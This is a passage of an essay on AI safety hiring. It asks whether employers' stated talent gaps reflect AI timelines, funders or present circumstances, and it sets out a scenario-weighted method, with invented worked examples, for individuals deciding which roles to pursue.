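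The forecast about Connectors is the best evidence that stated needs follow probability, because employers based it on what they expected AI to do. But they still preferred Iterators at the time. MATS added that, for the field as a whole, producing people who set research agendas may have higher expected value than producing more people to work on existing ones. That is a judgement about leverage, and it differs from what employers were asking for.

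Demand for security engineers could reflect leverage, because a stolen model could undo a lot of safety work in a fast scenario. It could also reflect probability, because companies need security in any future where their models are valuable. Or it could reflect an immediate need, since the risk of theft was already growing in spring 2026.

METR is the main exception to the pattern of circumstances shaping stated needs. It can raise more money than it can spend on staff, so it wants to grow to many times the size its present budget supports. But a larger METR would be useful in both 2027 and 2035, so this goal doesn't show which scenario its leaders have in mind. Much of the other new demand for evaluators comes from contracts and audit laws.

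The demand for European citizenship largely reflects employment rules. The EU AI Office requires it of technology specialists, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so the office can't hire a better-qualified American for those posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has well over 100 responsibilities. It had just over 125 staff at the time, or about one person per responsibility.

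The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a vacancy notice from July, advertises a post in the office's regulation and compliance unit. The Commission would still need lawyers to enforce the law even if every forecast of advanced AI moved back ten years.

The office's citizenship rule doesn't fully explain why the leaders who answered 80,000 Hours found European citizens with AI knowledge hard to hire. 80,000 Hours doesn't say which organizations mentioned this difficulty, and a think tank in Brussels might want Europeans too. Lawmakers may also have passed the AI Act partly because of what they expected from AI. If so, the office's needs reflect a forecast that is now several years old.

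The finding on Mandarin speakers is even harder to interpret. Forethought thinks China is more likely to lead in slow scenarios, so someone preparing for those has a reason to want Mandarin speakers. But Mandarin speakers could also help negotiate an emergency agreement in 2027. Or an organization may just need someone to read documents for a project on China.

### Do employers hire as if time were short?

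Employers' behavior may be better evidence of their needs than their requests are. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders of organizations and people who work on recruitment. Several interviewees were puzzled that posts attract hundreds of applications yet stay empty for months in a field that takes short timelines seriously. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a wrong hire. One senior candidate went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

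The harm from a slow hiring search depends on how much time the employer thinks is left. The table compares an eight-month search with a two-month one.

| Time until the important decisions | Work from a hire after 2 months | Work from a hire after 8 months | How much more productive the later hire must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 22 months | 16 months | 38% |
| 10 years | 118 months | 112 months | 5% |

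An employer that expects to have ten more years for its work can wait for a slightly better candidate, but one that expects two should wait only for a much better candidate, or when a wrong hire would do real damage. In a group of ten people, a bad hire might take up so much of the founder's time that leaving the post empty would be better.

The number of applications doesn't explain such delays. One organization received 670 applications for one job. Reading them all would take about 56 hours at five minutes each, the longest consideration time the article mentions. Inexperience may explain more. In eight accounts, candidates described interviewers who were still learning to assess people in fields such as operations and communications. A young organization would have that problem whatever it believed about timelines.

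Most of the interviewees were looking for work, so they had reason to find the process too slow, and the eight-month search is only one case. But if leaders are choosing staff for their leverage on short timelines, at least some haven't adjusted how they hire.

### What the interviewers asked

Asking employers for their reasons could have settled much of this, but MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours don't report asking respondents which scenario they had in mind. A leader could answer 80,000 Hours' question about future hiring by looking at next year's budget, without considering any scenario.

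In the comments on the 2024 MATS survey, a reader suggested that adding Iterators to a crowded research area might still be worthwhile if timelines are short and the field needs usable results quickly. The lead author replied that the need for Iterators probably holds on long timelines too, at least as advice for the next few months, because employers had a huge backlog of experiments. That reply suggests that the need reflects employers' current circumstances.

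The same author called job openings and grantmakers' preferences "a decent proxy" for the gap between the researchers the field has and the mix it ought to have. This is reasonable if employers and funders have already chosen the right work. Otherwise, the openings show only what they need to continue the work they chose.

Three more questions for employers would help separate the explanations. The first is whether the employer would want the same person if AI research were certain not to become automated before 2045. If so, the request doesn't depend much on timelines. The second is whom the employer would hire with twice the budget, which would show how much the answer depends on money. The third is whether the employer expects the future in which this person would matter most, since an employer that plans by leverage might well say no.

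### How funders and editors shape the requests

Nonprofits can hire only for work that somebody pays for. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders, estimates that Coefficient Giving donated $400 million to AI safety in 2025, a little over 70% of the total from all listed funders. Coefficient is expected to give $1 billion in 2026, but its share would fall to about 56% because the other funders' combined giving is expected to grow faster. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders also give to each other.

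*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The comparison is loose for AI safety, where several other funders are active. But a nonprofit that needs a grant has good reason to propose work that Coefficient wants and to hire people who can do it.

Other funders want different work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, favors restrictions on AI such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches, which would create jobs for lawyers and hardware engineers. Macroscopic Ventures supports work on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between them, which might suit philosophers and game theorists. If Macroscopic had Coefficient's budget, employers would probably report different gaps, even with no change in AI itself.

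In the 2024 survey, funders of independent research wanted more proposals in existing directions, so yams and colleagues concluded that these funders would prefer Iterators to Connectors. The team also saw few openings for theorists whose work doesn't build on today's AI methods, because jobs and funding were concentrated elsewhere. MATS interviewed both funders and employers, so a funder's preference may have counted twice, once in its own answer and again in the answers of organizations it funds.

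Job boards also filter the openings they show. 80,000 Hours lists jobs that its staff think could help solve an important problem or teach useful skills, so it may list a job mainly for what a person would learn there. For familiar employers and types of job, the staff normally spend less than a minute on each decision. They warn that the number of jobs listed in an area doesn't indicate its importance.

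The selection matters most at AI companies, because the board's policy is to leave out jobs that make the leading companies' models more capable. At one point the staff also restricted OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work. Suppose a company has 900 openings for making models more capable, 50 in security and 50 in safety research. Security would be 5% of its openings but half of the jobs the board lists. So the large share of security jobs among AI companies' listings partly reflects what the staff exclude.

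The exclusions are sensible for a job board that wants to help people do good, but they reflect 80,000 Hours' judgement about which work is valuable, not the companies'. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people with other views on AI timelines or risk may disagree with its change of focus. Those people should also be more cautious about the needs it reports.

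### The case that employers do judge leverage

Many AI safety nonprofits exist because a founder thought some important work was neglected. Funders then chose them over other groups, and the largest funder is now planning specifically for short timelines. A hiring need stated by one of these nonprofits may therefore reflect a judgement about leverage, even if the manager who wrote the job advertisement never thought about scenarios.

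Employers also look for staff who think about such questions. Those in BlueDot's sample wanted people who could explain why the work matters to them and, ideally, had made career choices that reflected it. Organizations interviewed at the end of 2025 recommended that researchers learn about forecasting, which threats are plausible and what different research agendas assume. Employers who value this kind of thinking presumably also use it when they decide whom to hire next.

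This is a good reason to think that the kind of work a nonprofit does reflects leverage, but a much weaker reason to think that the next job it advertises does. A founder may have started a group to test dangerous models because of a view about the next five years. The group needs an operations manager because it has grown to 30 people, and it would need one even if the founder's view were wrong.

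A founder's judgement can also go out of date. A group founded to prepare for slow AI progress may keep hiring until its grants run out, even if its staff now expect fast progress. Recent funding decisions are probably better evidence than vacancies at older organizations of what informed people now think is valuable. But a funder's view that a project is worth $5 million doesn't show how much one more employee would add.

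The argument applies less to AI companies, which also hire to protect their products and reputations, and to public bodies, which have to do what the law requires. A candidate for a job there could judge its leverage better by what it would let them change than by how badly the employer wants to fill it.

### Work that nobody is hiring for

Surveys of organizations leave out the hiring needs of those that don't exist yet. The commenter who compared asking research groups about Connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants made this point about one type of researcher. It applies to every role in a new organization, including its first engineer and its head of policy.

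The 2024 survey's lead author explained that the team had said little about new organizations partly because their needs seemed tied to "AI safety macrostrategy," the question of what the field as a whole should do. The survey therefore covers needs that existing employers could report without answering that question, and leaves out those where leverage would matter most.

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn wrote that a lot of talent was going unused because existing organizations weren't growing fast enough to absorb it. He had recently started one, Apollo Research, and admitted that he was biased. If he was right, the number of vacancies understated how many people could have done useful work.

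Ryan Kidd of MATS made a similar case in *AI safety undervalues founders* in November 2025. He said grantmakers had sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organizations, and he wanted funders to invite proposals specifically for starting them. He estimated that the number of researchers in the field was growing by 25% a year, which would make it six times as large in eight years. The low end of the growth he had in mind was tenfold, which would require about 33% a year over the same period. Kidd disclosed a conflict of interest, since he runs an organization that trains people for the field.

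A critic replied in the comments that someone who only wants the field to grow can join a large employer, and that a new organization needs a founder with a good strategic understanding of AI risk. The critic thought young founders without that understanding would tend to sell training environments to AI companies. Kidd answered that he knew of only two such startups from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. Another commenter warned that it is easy to overestimate how much good a founder does through other people, because those people often drift toward easier problems that matter less.

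These objections are about which organizations people should start, so the surveys still miss gaps even if the objections are right. Some of the missing work may be theoretical research with little funding. Some may be in countries where few employers advertise in English, since 80,000 Hours says its job board underrepresents jobs outside the United States and Britain, as well as jobs at new organizations it hasn't heard of.

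Existing organizations may also fail to recognize jobs that are standard in other industries. A few interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* gave product management and strategic communications as examples. One interviewee had about 15 years of senior experience with digital products and found that organizations couldn't think of a use for it. An employer that can't describe such a job won't report a shortage of people to do it, even if a product manager could help its researchers turn their work into something other people use.

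A lack of jobs doing some kind of work is weak evidence that the work is valuable, because nobody hires people for useless work either. It helps to find out whether funders have considered the idea. If several have read a good proposal and turned it down, they may have seen a problem the applicant missed. But if none has had time to read one, the lack of jobs is hardly any evidence against the work.

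## Working out what a gap means for one person

Since most stated needs reflect employers' present circumstances, a candidate has to work out separately how much good they would do by filling one. That takes seven steps:

1. Find out which kind of gap it is.
2. Estimate the chance of being hired.
3. Estimate the lead time.
4. Estimate what would happen to the post otherwise.
5. Weight the useful years by scenario.
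6. Multiply by personal fit.
7. Check what would still be useful if the plan failed.

This order saves effort because one conversation with an employer can rule out an option before anyone has to guess when AI research will become automated.

### Is there a job, and can this person get it?

A candidate can learn what kind of gap an employer has by asking whether it has money for the post, how long the post has been open, and how many applicants could have done the job. If the employer turned good people away because nobody could supervise them, one more good applicant won't help. People often make the mistake of applying a statement about the whole field to one part of it. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* recommends talking about specific problem areas or projects, because each has its own shortages.

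Jobs can also be hard to get despite a shortage. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes an applicant's year of rejections from effective altruism organizations. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The post also records how many hours each application took, mostly for work tests. General ability clearly wasn't enough for this applicant, but this is only one person, and medical training may have counted for little in those jobs.

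The most direct way to estimate the chance of being hired is to apply. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* suggests applying for many jobs as an experiment, because employers have watched many people succeed and fail. Reaching the final round at three employers out of eight is encouraging even without an offer. It also helps to ask people with a similar background how their attempts went, but the answers will be too optimistic because those who gave up are harder to find.

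Well-known employers may be the hardest to get into. A commenter on *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* recalled that one round of adviser hiring drew about 500 applicants, and bet that many other useful roles got few or no applications from readers of the forum where it was posted.

### Lead time and replacement

Lead time includes waiting as well as training, and people often count only the training. For example, LASR Labs in London runs a 13-week research program. According to Larkin, it closed applications for its winter round on September 20, 2026, and the cohort after that runs from June to September 2027. Someone who decided to apply on September 21 would finish about a year later and then have to find a job and learn to do it.

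Other routes are faster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd says people can get into operations, communications and policy roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI, although many of these jobs are very competitive. He suggests asking people in the field what to do next to be in the best position for a particular job in three months. Their answers are better evidence of how long the move will take than a general estimate for the field, especially if they have made the same move themselves.

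To estimate how replaceable someone would be, 80,000 Hours recommends asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* adds more detailed questions about how much the other candidates would achieve in the role, what they would do if they didn't get it, and how large a yearly donation the employer would accept instead of this person's work. An employer has reason to flatter someone it wants to hire, so asking what happened the last time its first choice said no may be more revealing.

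Taking a job can still achieve something even if somebody else would otherwise have done it. 80,000 Hours points out that even if half of a large benefit would have happened anyway, the other half is still large. Likewise, a person who takes a job that makes AI more dangerous can't excuse it by saying that someone else would have taken it. They may still cause some of the harm, and they could damage their character and reputation or encourage others to do the same.

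### Scenarios, personal fit and a fallback

The next step is to multiply the years of useful work in each scenario by the leverage per year, then weight the result by the scenario's probability. It is safer to check whether the choice changes across forecasts from several people who disagree than to plan for a single date, which is the usual mistake.

Two people with the same forecast may need different plans, because a young person's ability to help is still growing. Todd guesses that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. The graduate should therefore aim for a somewhat later scenario than an official whose influence has stopped growing.

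Personal fit is how productive someone would be in a role compared with a typical person hired for it. People often compare themselves with their friends or with the public instead. Someone may be far more analytical than most people and still be an average AI safety researcher.

Fit is also hard to predict. 80,000 Hours cites a meta-analysis of hundreds of studies of hiring tests, in which even the best method, the structured interview, had a correlation of only 0.42 with job performance. At that correlation, people who do extremely well in the interview will on average be less than half as far above average in the job as they were in the interview. Unstructured interviews, the method closest to relying on intuition, had a correlation of 0.19, and years of experience had a correlation of 0.07.

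80,000 Hours suggests starting with short tests. A person might spend a few hours reading and talking to somebody in the field, then about 20 hours on more conversations and a book or two, then one to four weeks on a real project. They would commit to an internship or a degree only after these tests. If they ask experts to judge their chances, they should average at least five opinions.

The last step is to ask what the person would have left if no employer hired them, if the need disappeared, or if AI learned to do the job. Todd discussed one way to plan for this, the ABZ framework, in SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026). Plan A is the preferred option, plan B is a set of nearby alternatives, and plan Z is a safe fallback if everything else fails. The best evidence for a plan B is that other employers already pay for the same skills, but people tend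 to assume that one will turn up.

The steps fit together like this:

value of trying = (chance of being hired × value if hired) + (chance of not being hired × value of the fallback)

value if hired = useful years, weighted by scenario and leverage × (personal fit − replacement)

A typical hire has a personal fit of 1. Replacement is the chance that somebody else would fill the post, multiplied by how productive that person would be.

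### An engineering manager's choice

Suppose an engineering manager is choosing between managing AI safety researchers and becoming one. All the figures here are invented. The manager would need six months to learn the basics of AI safety research and start as a research manager, or two years to retrain as a researcher.

The Short scenario is 30% likely. In it, the important decisions are two years away and each year of work has a leverage of 3. The Long scenario is 70% likely, and there the decisions are nine years away and each year of work has a leverage of 1. A year of typical management counts as much as a year of typical research.

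| | Management | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Useful years in the Short scenario | 1.5 | 0 |
| Useful years in the Long scenario | 8.5 | 7 |
| Short scenario's contribution | 0.3 × 3 × 1.5 = 1.35 | 0 |
| Long scenario's contribution | 0.7 × 1 × 8.5 = 5.95 | 0.7 × 1 × 7 = 4.9 |
| Score | 7.3 | 4.9 |

Assuming this person would be a typical manager, research is the better choice only if they would be about 1.5 times as productive as a typical researcher (7.3 ÷ 4.9). Management leads by 2.4, but nearly half of that lead (1.05) comes from starting a year and a half earlier in the Long scenario and so doesn't depend on short timelines.

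The next step is to account for replacement, the work someone else would do if this person didn't take the post. Without them, the management post has a 50% chance of staying empty and a 50% chance of going to someone 80% as good as a typical manager. On average, 40% of the work would happen anyway, so the person adds 60% of 7.3, or 4.38. The research post would go to someone else 95% of the time, and that person would be 90% as good as a typical researcher. This means 85.5% of the work would happen anyway, so a typical researcher adds only 14.5% of 4.9, or 0.71.

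A typical hire would therefore do about six times as much good by managing. An exceptional researcher with a fit of about 1.75 would match the 4.38 from managing, since 4.9 × (1.75 − 0.855) ≈ 4.38. The required fit is well below six because everything they do beyond what the replacement would have done is their own contribution.

The threshold changes with the probability of the Short scenario, but perhaps less than people who argue about timelines would expect.

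| Probability of the Short scenario | Management score | Research score | Research fit needed, after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.5 | 7.0 | 1.58 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 6.3 | 1.63 |
| 30% | 7.3 | 4.9 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.97 |
| 70% | 5.7 | 2.1 | 2.48 |

Even someone who is certain that the Short scenario won't happen would need to be 1.58 times as productive as a typical researcher. The threshold depends more on what the employer would do without this person. If it would definitely fill the management post with the candidate who is 80% as good, the threshold falls from 1.75 to about 1.15. An honest answer from the employer could therefore be more useful than months of reading about forecasts, at least for people who put the probability of the Short scenario below 50%.

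The threshold is lower if the people who miss out on these jobs do something else useful. If each would do half as much good elsewhere as in one of these jobs, the threshold falls to about 1.62. By taking other work, they might also free somebody else to move, but nobody can trace that chain very far.

The calculation so far assumes that the person is equally likely to get either job and that a manager is worth no more than a researcher. If a manager were worth twice as much, the threshold would rise to about 2.6. It would rise further under yams's estimate of 2.5 to 5 employees per manager, but only if the employer can find a whole team to hire. The threshold would also rise to 2.6 if the person were half as likely to get the research job as the management job and had no alternative if they failed. But these chances depend partly on fit, since someone that productive should be more likely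 to get hired if they can prove it.

80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders in several fields in which the top 10% produced about half of all contributions and the bottom 50% about 15%. With those shares, at most about a quarter of people can have a fit of 1.75 or more, meaning that they produce at least 1.75 times the average. AI safety may be less unequal than that, and some of the differences come from luck. An engineering manager who has never done research can't know whether they belong in that quarter. They would learn much more from a one-month research project than from more arithmetic, and it would delay the management job only slightly.

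### Comparative advantage

The engineering manager has treated everyone else's plans as fixed. If people can coordinate, someone may do more good in a job they are worse at. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with two people who could each do research or outreach. The numbers are units of good.

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, both should do it, for a total of 11. Suppose instead each role needs only one person, so a second adds nothing. They then achieve 8 if Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, and 6 if they swap.

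Dave should therefore do research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and would achieve more in outreach himself. Research is his comparative advantage because he gives up 3 units by doing it, while Carlie would give up 5.

If he looked only at personal fit, however, he would choose outreach, because he is 57% as productive as Carlie in outreach (4 ÷ 7) and 50% as productive in research.

In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a man named Matt each considered either running the organization or earning money to fund it. They decided that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive and Matt earned to give. This was the best arrangement even if Todd, choosing alone, might have had more impact as a donor.

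AI safety could have many similar cases. If most people who join the field want to do research, someone who is good at both research and management may be needed more as a manager. 80,000 Hours says it has seen several people who could have been researchers go into operations instead, where they probably had more impact.

But Todd and Matt knew each other and were choosing between the same two jobs. Applicants for AI safety jobs mostly don't know who else is applying. Comparative advantage matters only if other people will change their plans in response to yours. If Dave will do outreach whatever happens, Carlie adds nothing by joining him and should do research, which is worth 2.

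People in a community may also disagree about what is worth doing. Someone who thinks policy matters ten times as much as research has little reason to do research for a community that thinks the opposite, unless it offers something in return. In a large field, adding one person hardly changes the value of adding another, so there is less to gain from carefully matching people to roles.

Comparative advantage is much harder to estimate than fit, because a person has to know how good others are at every role they might take, rather than at just one. 80,000 Hours says it is quite uncertain about the whole subject. It suggests starting with the role in which a person would individually do the most good, then adjusting if there is evidence about the other candidates.

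A hiring manager may have some of that evidence. If the manager tells a candidate for a management job that every other finalist would otherwise do excellent research, and that the candidate wouldn't, the candidate has a good reason to take the job. 80,000 Hours thinks hiring managers already make some of these judgments, because they don't want to hire somebody who could do far more good elsewhere.

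### When everyone follows the same report

A report of a shortage can be accurate when it appears and still mislead most of its readers, because a plan that would be sensible for one reader may fail if many follow it. Suppose the field needs 50 more research managers, and 200 readers spend two years preparing for the role. Meanwhile, employers fill 25 of the posts by promoting staff and hiring from other industries. The 200 readers then compete for the remaining 25 jobs, so only one in eight gets one.

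Economists have described a similar pattern among engineers. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains it with the cobweb model, which the economist Richard Freeman applied to engineers in 1976. In this model, when demand for engineers jumps, as it did when the United States created NASA in 1958, wages rise at once and employers complain of shortages because new engineers need about four years of training.

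High wages for engineers attract more students to the field. When those students graduate, employers will hire all of them only if wages fall, and people start to talk of a glut. Enrollment then drops, and four years later employers may be short of engineers again. Economists call this a cobweb cycle, after the shape it makes on a graph of supply and demand.

The model works only if students assume that today's wages will last. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* suggests looking at wages over many years instead. Most AI safety roles have no long wage record, so a candidate can compare the shortages that employers reported in several years and ask them which shortages they expect five years from now.

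Operations work has already gone through part of such a cycle. 80,000 Hours published an article in 2018 about a shortage of operations staff in effective altruism. It later added a note that more people had become interested in the work, partly because of the article, and that the jobs seemed easier to fill. Someone who began a long course in 2018 to meet the need might have finished after the shortage had eased. Employers now say again that they can't find operations leaders, so a person who kept going and gained senior experience may have done well.

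The simple cobweb model leaves out people who already have the skills. The National Academies object that early models included only students, not workers who came from other fields or from abroad. Once the United States let in more skilled immigrants after 1990, the number of engineers could change within about a year. In AI safety, project managers from other industries could close a gap in research management long before a student finished training for it. Such a gap is therefore a poor reason for a student to choose a degree, though it is a good opportunity for someone who already manages projects.

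The shortage may not have existed. Kuehn and Salzman report that economists who studied wages, employment and graduate numbers in the 1950s and 1960s found little evidence of a classic shortage of engineers.

The need can also end before someone finishes training, even if other applicants haven't crowded in. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, stopped hiring research managers within two years of calling them its most important hire. The longer the training takes, the less weight a current shortage deserves. It may settle the choice for someone who could start next month, but someone who needs four years of training should mostly ignore it and choose skills that several kinds of employer are likely to want.

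### Money, family and burnout

Before comparing options, a person should rule out any that are impossible for them, even if those options score well. Someone with children in school may be unable to move to Washington, and someone with a mortgage may be unable to live on a fellowship stipend.

The costs are often larger than they look. Larkin lists MATS's stipend as $1,250 a week for 12 weeks, plus housing in Berkeley or a housing stipend in London. If a fellow's household at home spends $2,000 a week, it will be $9,000 short after the 12 weeks. If the fellow then spends another 13 weeks looking for a job, the household will need a further $26,000 from savings. Someone with only $10,000 in savings might do better to keep working and apply for jobs directly.

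Some programs pay more. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley offers $8,400 a month for five months, which might solve the money problem, but fellows must attend in person. MATS's residency for more independent researchers pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and requires only a third of the time at one of its offices, but it is much harder to qualify for than an introductory course.

Burnout can change the result more than any forecast can. Suppose the engineering manager takes the management job, works exhausting hours for 18 months, and then leaves the field for good. The Short scenario still contributes 1.35, but the Long scenario's contribution falls from 5.95 to 1.05, so the score drops by two thirds, from 7.3 to 2.4. An unsustainable pace makes sense only for someone who is fairly sure that little time remains and who can cope with being wrong.

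Rejection also wears people down. A candidate can limit this by deciding in advance when to stop applying, for example after six months or 15 applications, and what to do next. Todd suggests that people who get no offers either spend a year or two learning a useful skill wherever they can, such as at a startup or in government, or stay in their current job and help by donating or telling others about AI risk. A person who has already chosen one of these options is less likely to see a rejection as the end of the plan.

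### A student, a security engineer and a civil servant

Under the engineering manager's two scenarios, a student who left university now and became useful after one year would score 6.5. One who finished a four-year degree first would score 3.5, all from the Long scenario. The degree is therefore the better choice only if it makes the student more than about 1.9 times as productive.

A student who leaves university early could quite plausibly fail to get hired, because employers turn away many beginners for lack of supervisors. That student would gain nothing from those years and have no degree to fall back on. It is probably sensible to stay enrolled, try a project lasting a few weeks, and leave only for a firm job offer. If the student wants to work in policy, a summer in a government office would show whether the work suits and interests them. They shouldn't choose a specialty mainly because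 employers are short of it this year.

A mid-career security engineer might be useful within three months, which gives a score of 7.7. Even if AI took over the work after five years in the Long scenario, the score would be 4.9, compared with 0.7 for a beginner who needed four years of training. So automation risk isn't a good reason for the engineer to hesitate.

The engineer should put more effort into finding the right employer. A large AI company may have several good applicants for each post, while a small evaluator that runs dangerous tests may have nobody who can secure those tests. The engineer can ask both employers who would do the work if they didn't take the job. They could also apply before doing any further training, since a rejection would at least show what they need to learn. If the move fails, banks and hospitals will still want the engineer's skills.

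The civil servant may already meet the citizenship and clearance requirements that rule out many other candidates. If they could transfer to an AI post within three months, they would also score 7.7, compared with 4.9 for retraining as a technical researcher. It would be a mistake for them to resign to retrain just because they read that the field lacks researchers.

The civil servant's main uncertainty is whether the government has a funded post and whether its holder would have any influence. They can ask which decisions the previous holder influenced, and take a short course on AI in the meantime. If possible, they should arrange a secondment with a right to return, which would protect their income and let them go back if the post had no influence.
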